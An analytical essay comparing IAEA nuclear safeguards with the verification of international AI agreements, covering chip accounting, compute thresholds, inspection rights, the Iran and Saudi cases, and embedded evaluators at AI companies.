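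Safeguards are therefore statistical too. At a large plutonium plant, the IAEA can offer little more than probabilities, a limitation that people sometimes raise as an objection to AI inspections. But the IAEA has spent decades finding out how large its errors are. Its glossary lists the expected error for each type of plant, from 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants to 25% in waste stores, while nothing comparable exists for data centres.

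### Counting chips

No international body keeps accounts of AI chips, but it is fairly easy to see how one would. Each data centre, or each hall within it, would correspond to a material balance area. The operator would list every chip by serial number and record each arrival and removal. Chips can be counted individually, like fuel rods, so the records should match a physical count exactly.

Nobody needs to examine all of them. Suppose *d* chips out of *N* are missing and inspectors pick *n* serial numbers at random, asking to see each chip. The chance that any particular missing chip escapes the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*, and the chance that all of them escape is roughly that number multiplied by itself *d* times. If inspectors will tolerate a chance *b* of missing the gap altogether, solving for *n* gives the formula that the IAEA uses for drums and fuel assemblies:

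n = N(1 − b<sup>1/d</sup>)

With 100,000 declared chips, 1,000 of them missing and a 5% tolerance for failure, *n* comes to 300. The formula is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact answer is at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to safeguards. *n* depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing, so 300 checks would still be enough for a million chips with 10,000 missing. Smaller gaps take many more checks to find. If 100 chips out of 100,000 were missing, the agency would need about 2,950 checks. It would need about 26,000 if ten were missing, and 95,000 if only one were.

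The IAEA often accepts less than 95%. It usually chooses a sample size that gives a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of including a faulty item, which in the example would mean 230, 70 or 23 chips. Even at 20%, an operator who faces that chance every month for a year has only about a 7% chance of escaping every time.

This arithmetic assumes that an inspector who looks at a missing chip's slot will realise that the chip is missing. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion suggests how an operator might prevent this:

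- An operator can put a dummy in place of the real item. A circuit board with a copied serial number would fool an inspector who only reads labels. If each check exposed a dummy only half the time, 300 checks would find the gap with a probability of about 78%, and inspectors would need about 600 to get back to 95%. A better check would have the chip sign a message with a secret key built in at the factory.
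- Material can come on loan from another plant for the duration of the inspection. Chips are easy to lend, since a truck can carry thousands. Inspectors could respond by checking several sites on the same day, or by sealing the racks at one site before they go on to the next.
- The operator can exaggerate what it has thrown away. Chips fail, and a site that falsely wrote off 2% of its 100,000 chips would have 2,000 to use elsewhere without any gap in its books. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips, or see them destroyed.

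Seals and cameras would work at data centres, with some inconvenience. A cask of spent fuel can stay closed for years, but technicians often open server racks to replace parts, so a camera over the loading bay would probably be more useful than a seal on every rack.

Inspectors can check an operator's list of chips by sampling from it at random, but to find chips missing from the list they need another source, such as the manufacturers' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking random samples of chips from the factory to the end of their lives, checking at intervals where each chip is and who owns it. Small buyers could be exempt. An operator that bought 100,000 chips and declared 90,000 would struggle to keep the other 10,000 out of the sample, because the serial numbers would come from the manufacturer's records.

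The scheme would first have to account for a large number of existing chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and production has grown since. Many have passed through resellers, and some through smugglers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would have intelligence and police agencies find these chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The IAEA faces a similar problem when a country with an old nuclear programme joins, as North Korea's first declaration showed. The search for chips would be wider, though, because they are in thousands of buildings, whereas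 North Korea had one reprocessing plant at Yongbyon.

### From chips to computing power

Rules on AI usually limit floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than chips. We can convert a number of chips into operations with the same multiplication we used to check the training line of the sample declaration. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 7 hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 29 days. Newer chips are several times faster.

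MIRI's draft sets far lower limits than existing laws. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence, and they chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Several models that anyone can download already exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>).

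The limit determines how many chips would have to go missing to matter, and so how thoroughly inspectors have to check. The table shows how many of the H100-like chips described above would reach each limit in one year.

| Limit on training | Time for 100,000 chips to reach it | Chips that would reach it in a year | Checks needed to find that many missing from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 4 minutes | 1 | 95,000 |
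| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 7 hours | 80 | About 3,700 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29 days | About 7,900 | 38 |

The number of chips in the third column is the closest AI equivalent of a significant quantity. The inspectors' task is almost trivial at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and laborious but possible at 10<sup>24</sup>, but at 10<sup>22</sup> they would have to look at nearly every chip in the building. The parallel with plutonium is imperfect because a stolen chip does more computation the longer someone keeps it, while eight kilograms of plutonium remain eight kilograms. Even 1,000 missing chips would take about 29 days to break MIRI's ban and nearly eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, so an inspector who found them after a week would be in time in either case.

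The second column is harder for an agency to handle, because someone can still use chips that are all present and correctly listed to break the ban overnight. Counting the chips would not reveal this, so inspectors also need an account of what the chips were used for.

Such an account resembles the one for a reprocessing plant, because inspectors have to measure computing work rather than count it. They would estimate how many operations the site performed in a period, subtract the declared work, including training and customer use, and see what remained. Over a year the 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> is about 0.08% of that, close to the 0.1% that one significant quantity represents at the 8-tonne plutonium plant. If inspectors could measure computing work as accurately as the IAEA measures plutonium, with an error of 1%,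 the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or forty banned runs. With an error of 5% it would be about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so inspectors could miss two runs at California's threshold.

Shorter accounting periods would help more for chips than in the plutonium plant, because nobody has to stop the machines to take a reading. If the whole site did a banned run in one night, the run would use 29% of that day's capacity and stand out. An operator who set aside 80 chips and ran them all year would again be hard to detect.

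Power readings are the obvious first source for such an account. A site that declares light use by customers but draws full power day and night would need to explain the discrepancy. But a meter cannot show what the chips were computing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of 20 possible mechanisms, reports that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for power readings. Small training runs would also be hard to detect. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. That would be 0.1% of the supply at the 150-megawatt site in the sample declaration, and the power used for air conditioning might vary by more than that on a warm afternoon.

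Network readings help distinguish training from other work, because chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, while chips that answer separate customers exchange much less. Ansari reports that software using power, network and chip readings has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. No one has systematically tested it against an operator who was trying to. Even at 95% accuracy, most alarms can be false if violations are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them undeclared training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs along with about fifty innocent jobs, so more than four alarms in five would be false.

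Governments do none of this. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on the computing figures that developers report, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues offer the most complete plan for doing better. They split the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared training run or use of a model took place as described, that the model and data have the properties the rule requires, that no other large workloads ran at the known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. An operator who wants to cheat will exploit the task that inspectors do worst, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. Excellent accounts at known sites would be of little use if a secret site had a 90% chance of going undetected.

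They then describe six layers, each a set of methods that could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work | Early versions are on sale, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy a random sample of the data passing between chips | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
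| Power and other sensors | Sensors estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat parts of it | Needs research, manufacture and installation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
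| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties; hard for others to check |

In the sensor layer, trusted computers repeat a sample of the developer's work, and the sampling arithmetic is the same as for the chip count. Suppose a developer hands over a training run in 1,000 segments, 100 of them false. Repeating 30 segments chosen at random would give about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. The difficulty is recognising it, because two honest runs of the same program can differ slightly, and a clever developer might construct a false segment that appears to reproduce. Baker and colleagues list tests against such forgeries as an open research problem.

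Security features inside the chips would provide the clearest view, since every other method infers a chip's activity from outside. They are also the hardest to trust, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading chip companies, and a hardware fault often cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counter was designed for finding faults, and the owner could alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that a counter suitable for verification would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common.

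Ansari sensibly suggests that these devices need only show when someone has tampered with them, which is the standard that IAEA seals meet. Making a chip that nobody can tamper with may be impossible, particularly against a government's laboratories. Inspectors would have to come back and check the chips for signs of tampering, so the approach depends on their right to enter the data centre.

The layers that could start soonest all depend on people. Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a chance of almost 88%. But whistleblowers, interviews and spies often draw on the same few people. If ten loyal engineers run a secret project, all three methods may fail for the same reason. So an agency would have less protection than the number of layers suggests, at least until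 the network taps and sensors are ready.

The six layers also have a lower limit on project size, which matters for MIRI's proposal. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three thousand H100-like chips would do about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in three months, ten times MIRI's threshold for a ban and a thousand times its threshold for monitoring. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might eventually catch smaller projects, but they doubt that sensors or staff reports would. MIRI would reduce the problem by moving chips into monitored facilities, leaving few outside. That might work for the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it seems unlikely to work for the monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup>, which a single H100-like chip can reach in under ten months.

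### Compute as a weakening proxy

Even with perfect accounts of computing power, an agency could learn less from them each year about what models can do, mainly because of progress in algorithms, which Belfield concedes would weaken the case for compute thresholds. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three years and 10<sup>24</sup> in less than seven. To keep catching such a model, the agency would have to lower its limit at the same pace. In the 100,000-chip data centre, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would reduce the number of missing chips that mattered from about 7,900 to 80 and raise the number of checks from 38 to about 3,700, before allowing for faster chips.

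Scher and colleagues accept this and would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training. That closes the gap in principle, but inspectors cannot weigh or count ideas, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions. Baker and colleagues instead think it is probably impossible to hold back any particular ability forever, and that verification should concentrate on the newest models to give everyone else time to prepare defences. Their view seems more realistic for an agency that has to last for decades, although it helps little if there is no good defence against some ability.

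A second kind of progress does not appear in the training figure, and a limit on training would not account for it. Since 2024, developers have released models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these models generally do better the more computing they can use. An operator can also run a model a hundred times on the same task and keep the best attempt. The agency could also count the computing used to produce answers, but most of it is ordinary business, and a large total could come from one model running at length on a cyberattack or from ten million people asking for recipes.

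Reasoning models also make it harder for inspectors to distinguish training from use. Monitoring under MIRI's draft starts by establishing whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and then adjusting them to make the successful approaches more likely. For much of that time, the chips are doing the same work as when a model answers customers.

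Splitting up a training run poses a more familiar accounting problem. A developer who needs 8,000 chips could rent 400 from each of twenty companies in several countries, and no single supplier would notice anything unusual. The run would be slower because data takes longer to travel between sites, but methods for training over long distances are improving. Ansari notes that the software for recognising training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread out. The IAEA deals with scattered small holdings by combining them in one "catch-all" account for the whole country. An AI agency could similarly add up each customer's chip-hours across all suppliers, if the suppliers knew who their customers really were and their governments let them share the names.

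Copied model weights are the largest gap in compute accounts. When one state ships plutonium to another, the exporter records a removal and the importer records a receipt, and the IAEA matches the two. Downloading or stealing a trained model involves no training, so the country's compute account does not change. Developers can then fine-tune the copy, which means training it a little further on new material, or use its answers to teach a smaller model. Both usually take a small fraction of the original computing. A limit on training could still slow the appearance of new models, but it would give inspectors almost no information about where existing ones had gone. This is why the search for a unit that measures ability directly has started.

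Chip features could help somewhat. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of encrypting a model so that only approved chips can run it, which would make a stolen file useless elsewhere. This would not help with models that companies have already published. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a wallet. A single server with eight recent chips can run it, so anyone who wanted to connect such a copy to the power grid would need only eight chips. To have a 95% chance of noticing that eight chips were missing from 100,000, inspectors would have to check more than 31,000.

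## Inspection rights and access to sites, models and staff

Inspectors can do little with an operator's records if they cannot enter the building. The IAEA's right to enter comes from a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement and, if the state has accepted one, its Additional Protocol. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the standard text of both. Together, the two documents provide for four kinds of visit.

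| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection | Check the state's first report and later changes, and check material that crosses a border | Anywhere that the first report, or a visit to check it, indicates nuclear material | 1 week, or 24 hours for exports and imports |
| Routine inspection | Compare reports with records and material, and look for the causes of discrepancies | Agreed "strategic points" in declared plants, and the records | 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, 1 week for most others, none for some visits |
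| Special inspection | Settle doubts that the state's information leaves open | Places beyond the strategic points, with the state's agreement | As soon as possible after talks with the state |
| Complementary access (Additional Protocol only) | Check that the state has no undeclared material or activities | Any place on a nuclear site, other places the state has reported, and any location the IAEA names for taking samples | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit already under way at the site |

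Strategic points are places, agreed in advance by the state and the IAEA, where inspectors can measure material as it passes or check seals and cameras. Routine inspections are limited to these points. They are also the most common kind, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, so inspectors usually see only these points. Iraq could therefore work on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha while inspectors counted its reactor fuel. Complementary access was introduced to fix this. An inspector who is counting fuel in one building can now ask to see the locked building next door, and the state has two hours to open it. But the IAEA may not use this right to check a state's whole declaration line by line. It must give its reasons in writing and must normally let the state explain a discrepancy before asking for access.

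The safeguards agreement also limits how much time the IAEA can spend inspecting. For a plutonium plant, it allows at most 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The 8-tonne reprocessing plant discussed earlier could receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days a year, or a little over seven inspectors every day. Because of the square root, the limit only doubles for a plant four times as large, although its measurement errors in kilograms would be about four times as large. A power reactor gets at most 50 inspector-days a year.

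Environmental sampling, the dust testing that exposed North Korea's false declaration, makes up for some of these limits. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from sampling for several months at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, while it refurbished the building. When the inspectors took samples, they still found particles of enriched uranium. Delay therefore hinders nuclear inspectors less than it would hinder AI inspectors, who have few such traces to look for.

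Under managed access, a state can protect secrets that have nothing to do with compliance. It might cover a machine, switch off computer screens or lead inspectors along an agreed route. The Additional Protocol permits this to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, or withhold information that could help others build nuclear weapons. The arrangements must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

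### What a state may refuse

No state has to accept the Additional Protocol. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 47 of them had no Additional Protocol in force.

A state may also reject individual inspectors. The IAEA proposes each one by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to reply. Under the protocol, the state has three months, but the inspector is accepted if it does not object by then. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment specialists. The agreement permitted this, although the IAEA's governing board can consider repeated refusals that obstruct inspections.

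Special inspections are the hardest to carry out against a state's wishes, because the state must agree to the extra access. In an urgent case the board can order the state to cooperate, but it cannot force entry. The IAEA has tried to use special inspections only twice, in Romania in 1992, at a new government's request, and in North Korea, which refused.

A state can also refuse access only in part. If it says it cannot give access to a place outside its nuclear sites, it can offer an alternative, such as samples from a neighbouring plot. It can also have its officials accompany inspectors everywhere, provided they do not cause delay. But a state with a comprehensive agreement has no right to refuse routine inspections altogether.

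### The nuclear-weapon states and the bargain

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept inspections only under "voluntary offer" agreements. The IAEA therefore concludes only that nuclear material in the facilities it selected stayed in peaceful use, and draws no conclusion about each country as a whole.

The US agreement, signed in 1977, covers all facilities except those with "direct national security significance". The US government draws up the list of eligible facilities and may add or remove them as it sees fit, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a question-and-answer page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The IAEA then chooses from the list. According to an archived page from about 2012, the NRC had by then put more than 265 of the facilities it licenses on the list, but the IAEA was collecting accounts from only four.

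The NPT promised states that gave up nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted more, because they feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies, and perhaps expose their secrets, while American and British competitors faced none. As part of the bargain behind the treaty, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to accept inspections at American civilian sites, and Britain made a similar offer. The DTIRP, a Pentagon programme that prepares American sites for inspections, says the two offers were instrumental in winning over the major industrial states. The NRC still says the US agreement is meant to show other countries that inspections would not put their facilities at an economic disadvantage.

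The United States already had nuclear weapons, and inspections there were meant to address other governments' demand that it share the inconvenience. They were not meant to establish American compliance, and four inspected facilities out of 265 would have been too few to do so. With AI, the leading countries' compliance is the main thing to check. If the United States and China each listed the data centres eligible for inspection and left out anything relevant to national security, they could exclude most of the sites that matter, because the same chips can serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

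Belfield proposes that countries accept inspections in return for access to advanced chips and the benefits of AI. This bargain would attract countries that have neither, but it offers less to the United States, which designs most of the chips. The leading countries would have to gain something from each other, probably early warning of what the other side was building.

### Iran since June 2025

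Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it has consented to inspections. On June 13, 2025, Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and on June 22 the United States bombed three of them. According to an IAEA (2026) report to the board, inspectors stopped all verification when the attacks began. They have not returned to the bombed sites.

The most important thing inspectors can no longer check is Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. It contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should verify such material every month. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the attacks began, and that the IAEA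 does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

On September 9, 2025, in Cairo, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on how inspections would resume after the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. The text is not public, but Grossi told the IAEA's board that it covered all facilities in Iran and included reports on the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked. That month the board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

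After a second round of American and Israeli attacks, which began in February 2026, the United States and Iran concluded a memorandum in June. Under it, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). On June 24, Grossi pointed out that the memorandum explicitly put this work under IAEA supervision, and said of the inspections, "This is going to happen." An Iranian spokesman had denied the day before that inspectors were due at the bombed sites (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026). Within a month the two countries were fighting again, and each accused the other of breaking the memorandum first (Xinhua, *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?*, 2026). The memorandum expired on August 17 (Dominican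 Republic Post, *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires*, 2026).

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), they said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium. This is the unbroken record of visits, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors rely on old measurements. In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

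The legal position seems clear. The EU told the IAEA board that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. But Iran's worry has some basis, since an attacker could use an accurate report of where the uranium is to choose targets. An AI agency could face the same objection to its lists of data centres.

A long gap in inspections would also do more lasting damage to AI verification than to nuclear safeguards. If Iran lets inspectors back in, they can weigh the uranium and compare it with the 440.9 kg, but no such measurement would show how often someone had copied an AI model during the gap.

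### Fast inspections in Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement that does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reported in September that Grossi thought the extra measures Saudi Arabia was preparing came close to the Protocol.

The two governments have since sent the IAEA's board a text on those measures, which Reuters has seen. Inspectors could go anywhere on a "covered site" with two hours' notice if they were already there, and 24 hours' notice otherwise. The Additional Protocol sets the same notice times, but under this text they apply only at declared sites. Any enrichment or reprocessing would have to take place on a covered site, according to the Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *IAEA chief praises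 US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. As of November 18, Congress had not approved the cooperation agreement.

Grossi called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" while acknowledging that the Additional Protocol provides more access. Reuters notes that he is running for UN secretary-general and needs American support, or at least no American veto. There is still a reasonable case for the terms, since Saudi Arabia has only a small nuclear programme and fast access to its declared sites is better than slow access. However, Iraq's hidden work at Tarmiya was outside the places it had declared, so a two-hour rule for declared sites would not have brought inspectors there. A promise to enrich only on covered sites is useful if someone can check the other sites.

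AI negotiators may well find this kind of compromise attractive. Governments could agree to fast inspections at a dozen famous data centres and none anywhere else. Inspectors checking the grid rule would then have excellent access to the developer's two declared models but no access to the contractor's third model.

### What an AI inspector would need to see

An inspector checking the sample declaration would need access to five things.

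- The data centre, to count chips, read meters and check whether machines that the developer describes as isolated have a network connection. This is closest to a routine nuclear inspection.
- The model weights, to confirm that the model under examination is the one the developer declared. The developer could file a cryptographic hash of the weights in advance. This is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. Inspectors could recompute it on site without taking the weights away, but they would also have to check that the file matches the model customers are using.
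- The test logs, including failed runs, to see how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's full ability.
- The deployment settings, which include the model's standing instructions, the tools and accounts it can use, and the actions that need a person's approval. Someone can change many of these in a minute, so inspectors would need the history of changes as well as the current settings. Some would be with the grid operator and not the developer.
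- The staff, because engineers know about the tests that nobody wrote up and the shortcuts that became habits.

Interviewing staff would go beyond the IAEA's normal rights, since neither of its standard safeguards texts lists interviews as an inspection activity. To strengthen inspections in Iraq in November 2002, the UN Security Council had to grant a specific right to interview people in private, inside or outside the country.

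An AI agency would also need a different rule from the IAEA's on who operates the equipment. Nuclear inspectors may not run a plant or give orders to its staff, so they can only ask the operator to do something and watch. An AI inspector who could only watch a developer's employees use a model would learn little about its full ability, and would have to trust that the employees were trying to show it. Inspectors would need to put their own questions to the model, using tools they choose.

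Even two hours' notice gives an operator time to copy or delete a model. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, and deleting it takes less. Unannounced visits would help, but an agency could not make enough of them to depend on surprise. It would do better to rely on evidence fixed before it gives notice, such as hashes filed earlier and logs that show any later alteration. An operator who replaced a model during those two hours would then have to explain why its hash no longer matched the one on file.

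### Inspecting states, firms or national regulators

IAEA inspectors visit individual plants, but their rights are against the state, which must make the plant's owner cooperate. In the United States, the statute reproduced by CounselStack requires the government to give the owner of a private site written notice before complementary access begins. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. The statute also keeps inspectors from seeing data on personnel, prices and research unless the Additional Protocol requires access to them. An AI treaty would need its own national law, and one copied from the nuclear statute would deny inspectors much of what they need to see, because evidence about a model's abilities is mostly research data.

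Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would monitor firms and facilities directly, as the IAEA does. It would start with the least intrusive checks, such as comparing a company's published safety policy with what independent testers found, and would send auditors into data centres only later. Belfield places this approach and a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues at opposite ends of a spectrum. Their International AI Organisation would certify whole jurisdictions. It is modelled on civil aviation, where a UN body audits each country's aviation authority and the authority inspects the airlines.

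| Who the agency inspects | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A state, through the sites it declares | The government is legally responsible for everything in the country | Inspectors depend on the government to get them in |
| Firms and their facilities | Inspectors see models and logs at first hand | Secret government projects may fall outside the system |
| National regulators | Far fewer foreign visitors, and regulators already have legal powers over firms | A government that wants to cheat controls the inspectors |

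Certifying national regulators would cost the least and probably meet the least resistance, but it would fail in the most serious cases, where the government itself is hiding the work. A Soviet biological weapons regulator would presumably have certified Biopreparat, which ran a secret weapons program, as a drug maker. Governments don't have the same motive to deceive in aviation, because they don't benefit when their own airliners crash.

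For the grid rule, a mix of international and national inspection seems best. Belfield expects frontier governance to concern only five to ten very large companies, few enough for international inspectors to visit directly. Grid operators are far more numerous, and national electricity regulators already know them. The agency could let those regulators carry out most inspections of control rooms while keeping a right to repeat some of them, chosen at random. The treaty would still have to make the state responsible for both AI developers and grid operators, so that a government laboratory could not avoid inspection on the grounds that it is not a company.

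### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing arrangement to resident AI inspectors is a private agreement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

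OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways of examining models' inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

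In some respects these evaluators are better placed than IAEA inspectors. Six people with near-employee access at one company is close to the seven a day that the IAEA's formula allows at a very large plutonium plant, and they are not limited to agreed strategic points. They can also publish their findings, whereas the IAEA sends its detailed findings to governments in confidence. But their access depends on the company, which chose them and agreed the terms. If the company ended the arrangement, no treaty would require it to readmit them, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners because of an unwelcome report. The evaluators also do not inspect the company's customers, so they would not normally see a grid operator's control room.

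Redaction is harder to assess from outside, because a reader of the published report could not tell whether a narrow redaction removed a method that would help a competitor or the one number that made the finding worrying. As with declarations, an agency could keep the full version for its own staff and publish only the redacted one.

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers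 in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak described being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, but an evaluator also needs to hear from staff without the company deciding afterwards which conversations were proper. The practical answer is to agree in advance what employees may tell an inspector, which channel they may use, and who judges complaints. For a treaty agency, the judge could not be the employer, and probably could not be the employer's government either.

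*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" that could be used to grade such arrangements. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system with restricted access, similar to the better outside testing at the time. At level 2, auditors see more private information and examine the company's practices as well as its models. Level 3 gives auditors still more access and relies less on the company's own statements. Level 4, the standard an international agreement would need, is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

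Nobody can yet reach level 4, because auditors cannot reliably rule out deception. They cannot prove that the logs they receive are complete, that the chips ran only what the logs record, or that the company has no other model elsewhere. Chip features and network taps might eventually provide such proof, but they still need years of development. The embedded evaluators appear to be above level 1, since their access is ongoing and broad. But even a level 3 audit would assume that the company is largely honest, while states negotiate verification because they do not assume each other's honesty.

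### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

Even if the technical problems were solved, governments might still refuse access. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) traces the reasons to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, and every visit was also a chance to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such visits.

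Neither figure, seven visits a year or three, came from a calculation. Suppose instruments recorded 70 doubtful tremors a year and one was a bomb test. Inspectors choosing at random would find it 10% of the time with seven visits and about 4% of the time with three. Good intelligence would improve the odds in both cases, but there is no scientific reason to call seven adequate and three worthless. Each government was deciding how much doubt and how much spying it would tolerate.

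Daley applies this to an imagined agreement between the United States and China, under which each would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of use. The same data could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. This risk grows as analysis improves, because software that is good at spotting a hidden training run is also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records, including those a rival stored years earlier.

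Daley argues that the result is a loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more certainty, which requires more intrusive inspections and so increases the fear of spying. Technically better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley proposes several remedies, and expects them to slow the loop rather than break it:

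- Filterability, which means designing each check so that it reveals whether a party complied and as little else as possible. The inspected party should be able to see what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a government's intelligence services.
- Testing doubts properly. When someone says that a cheat could evade the system, a jointly trusted panel should try it under agreed assumptions and publish the degree of uncertainty but not the method. Critics could then not keep raising the required standard with untested possibilities.
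- Joint technical trials before negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.
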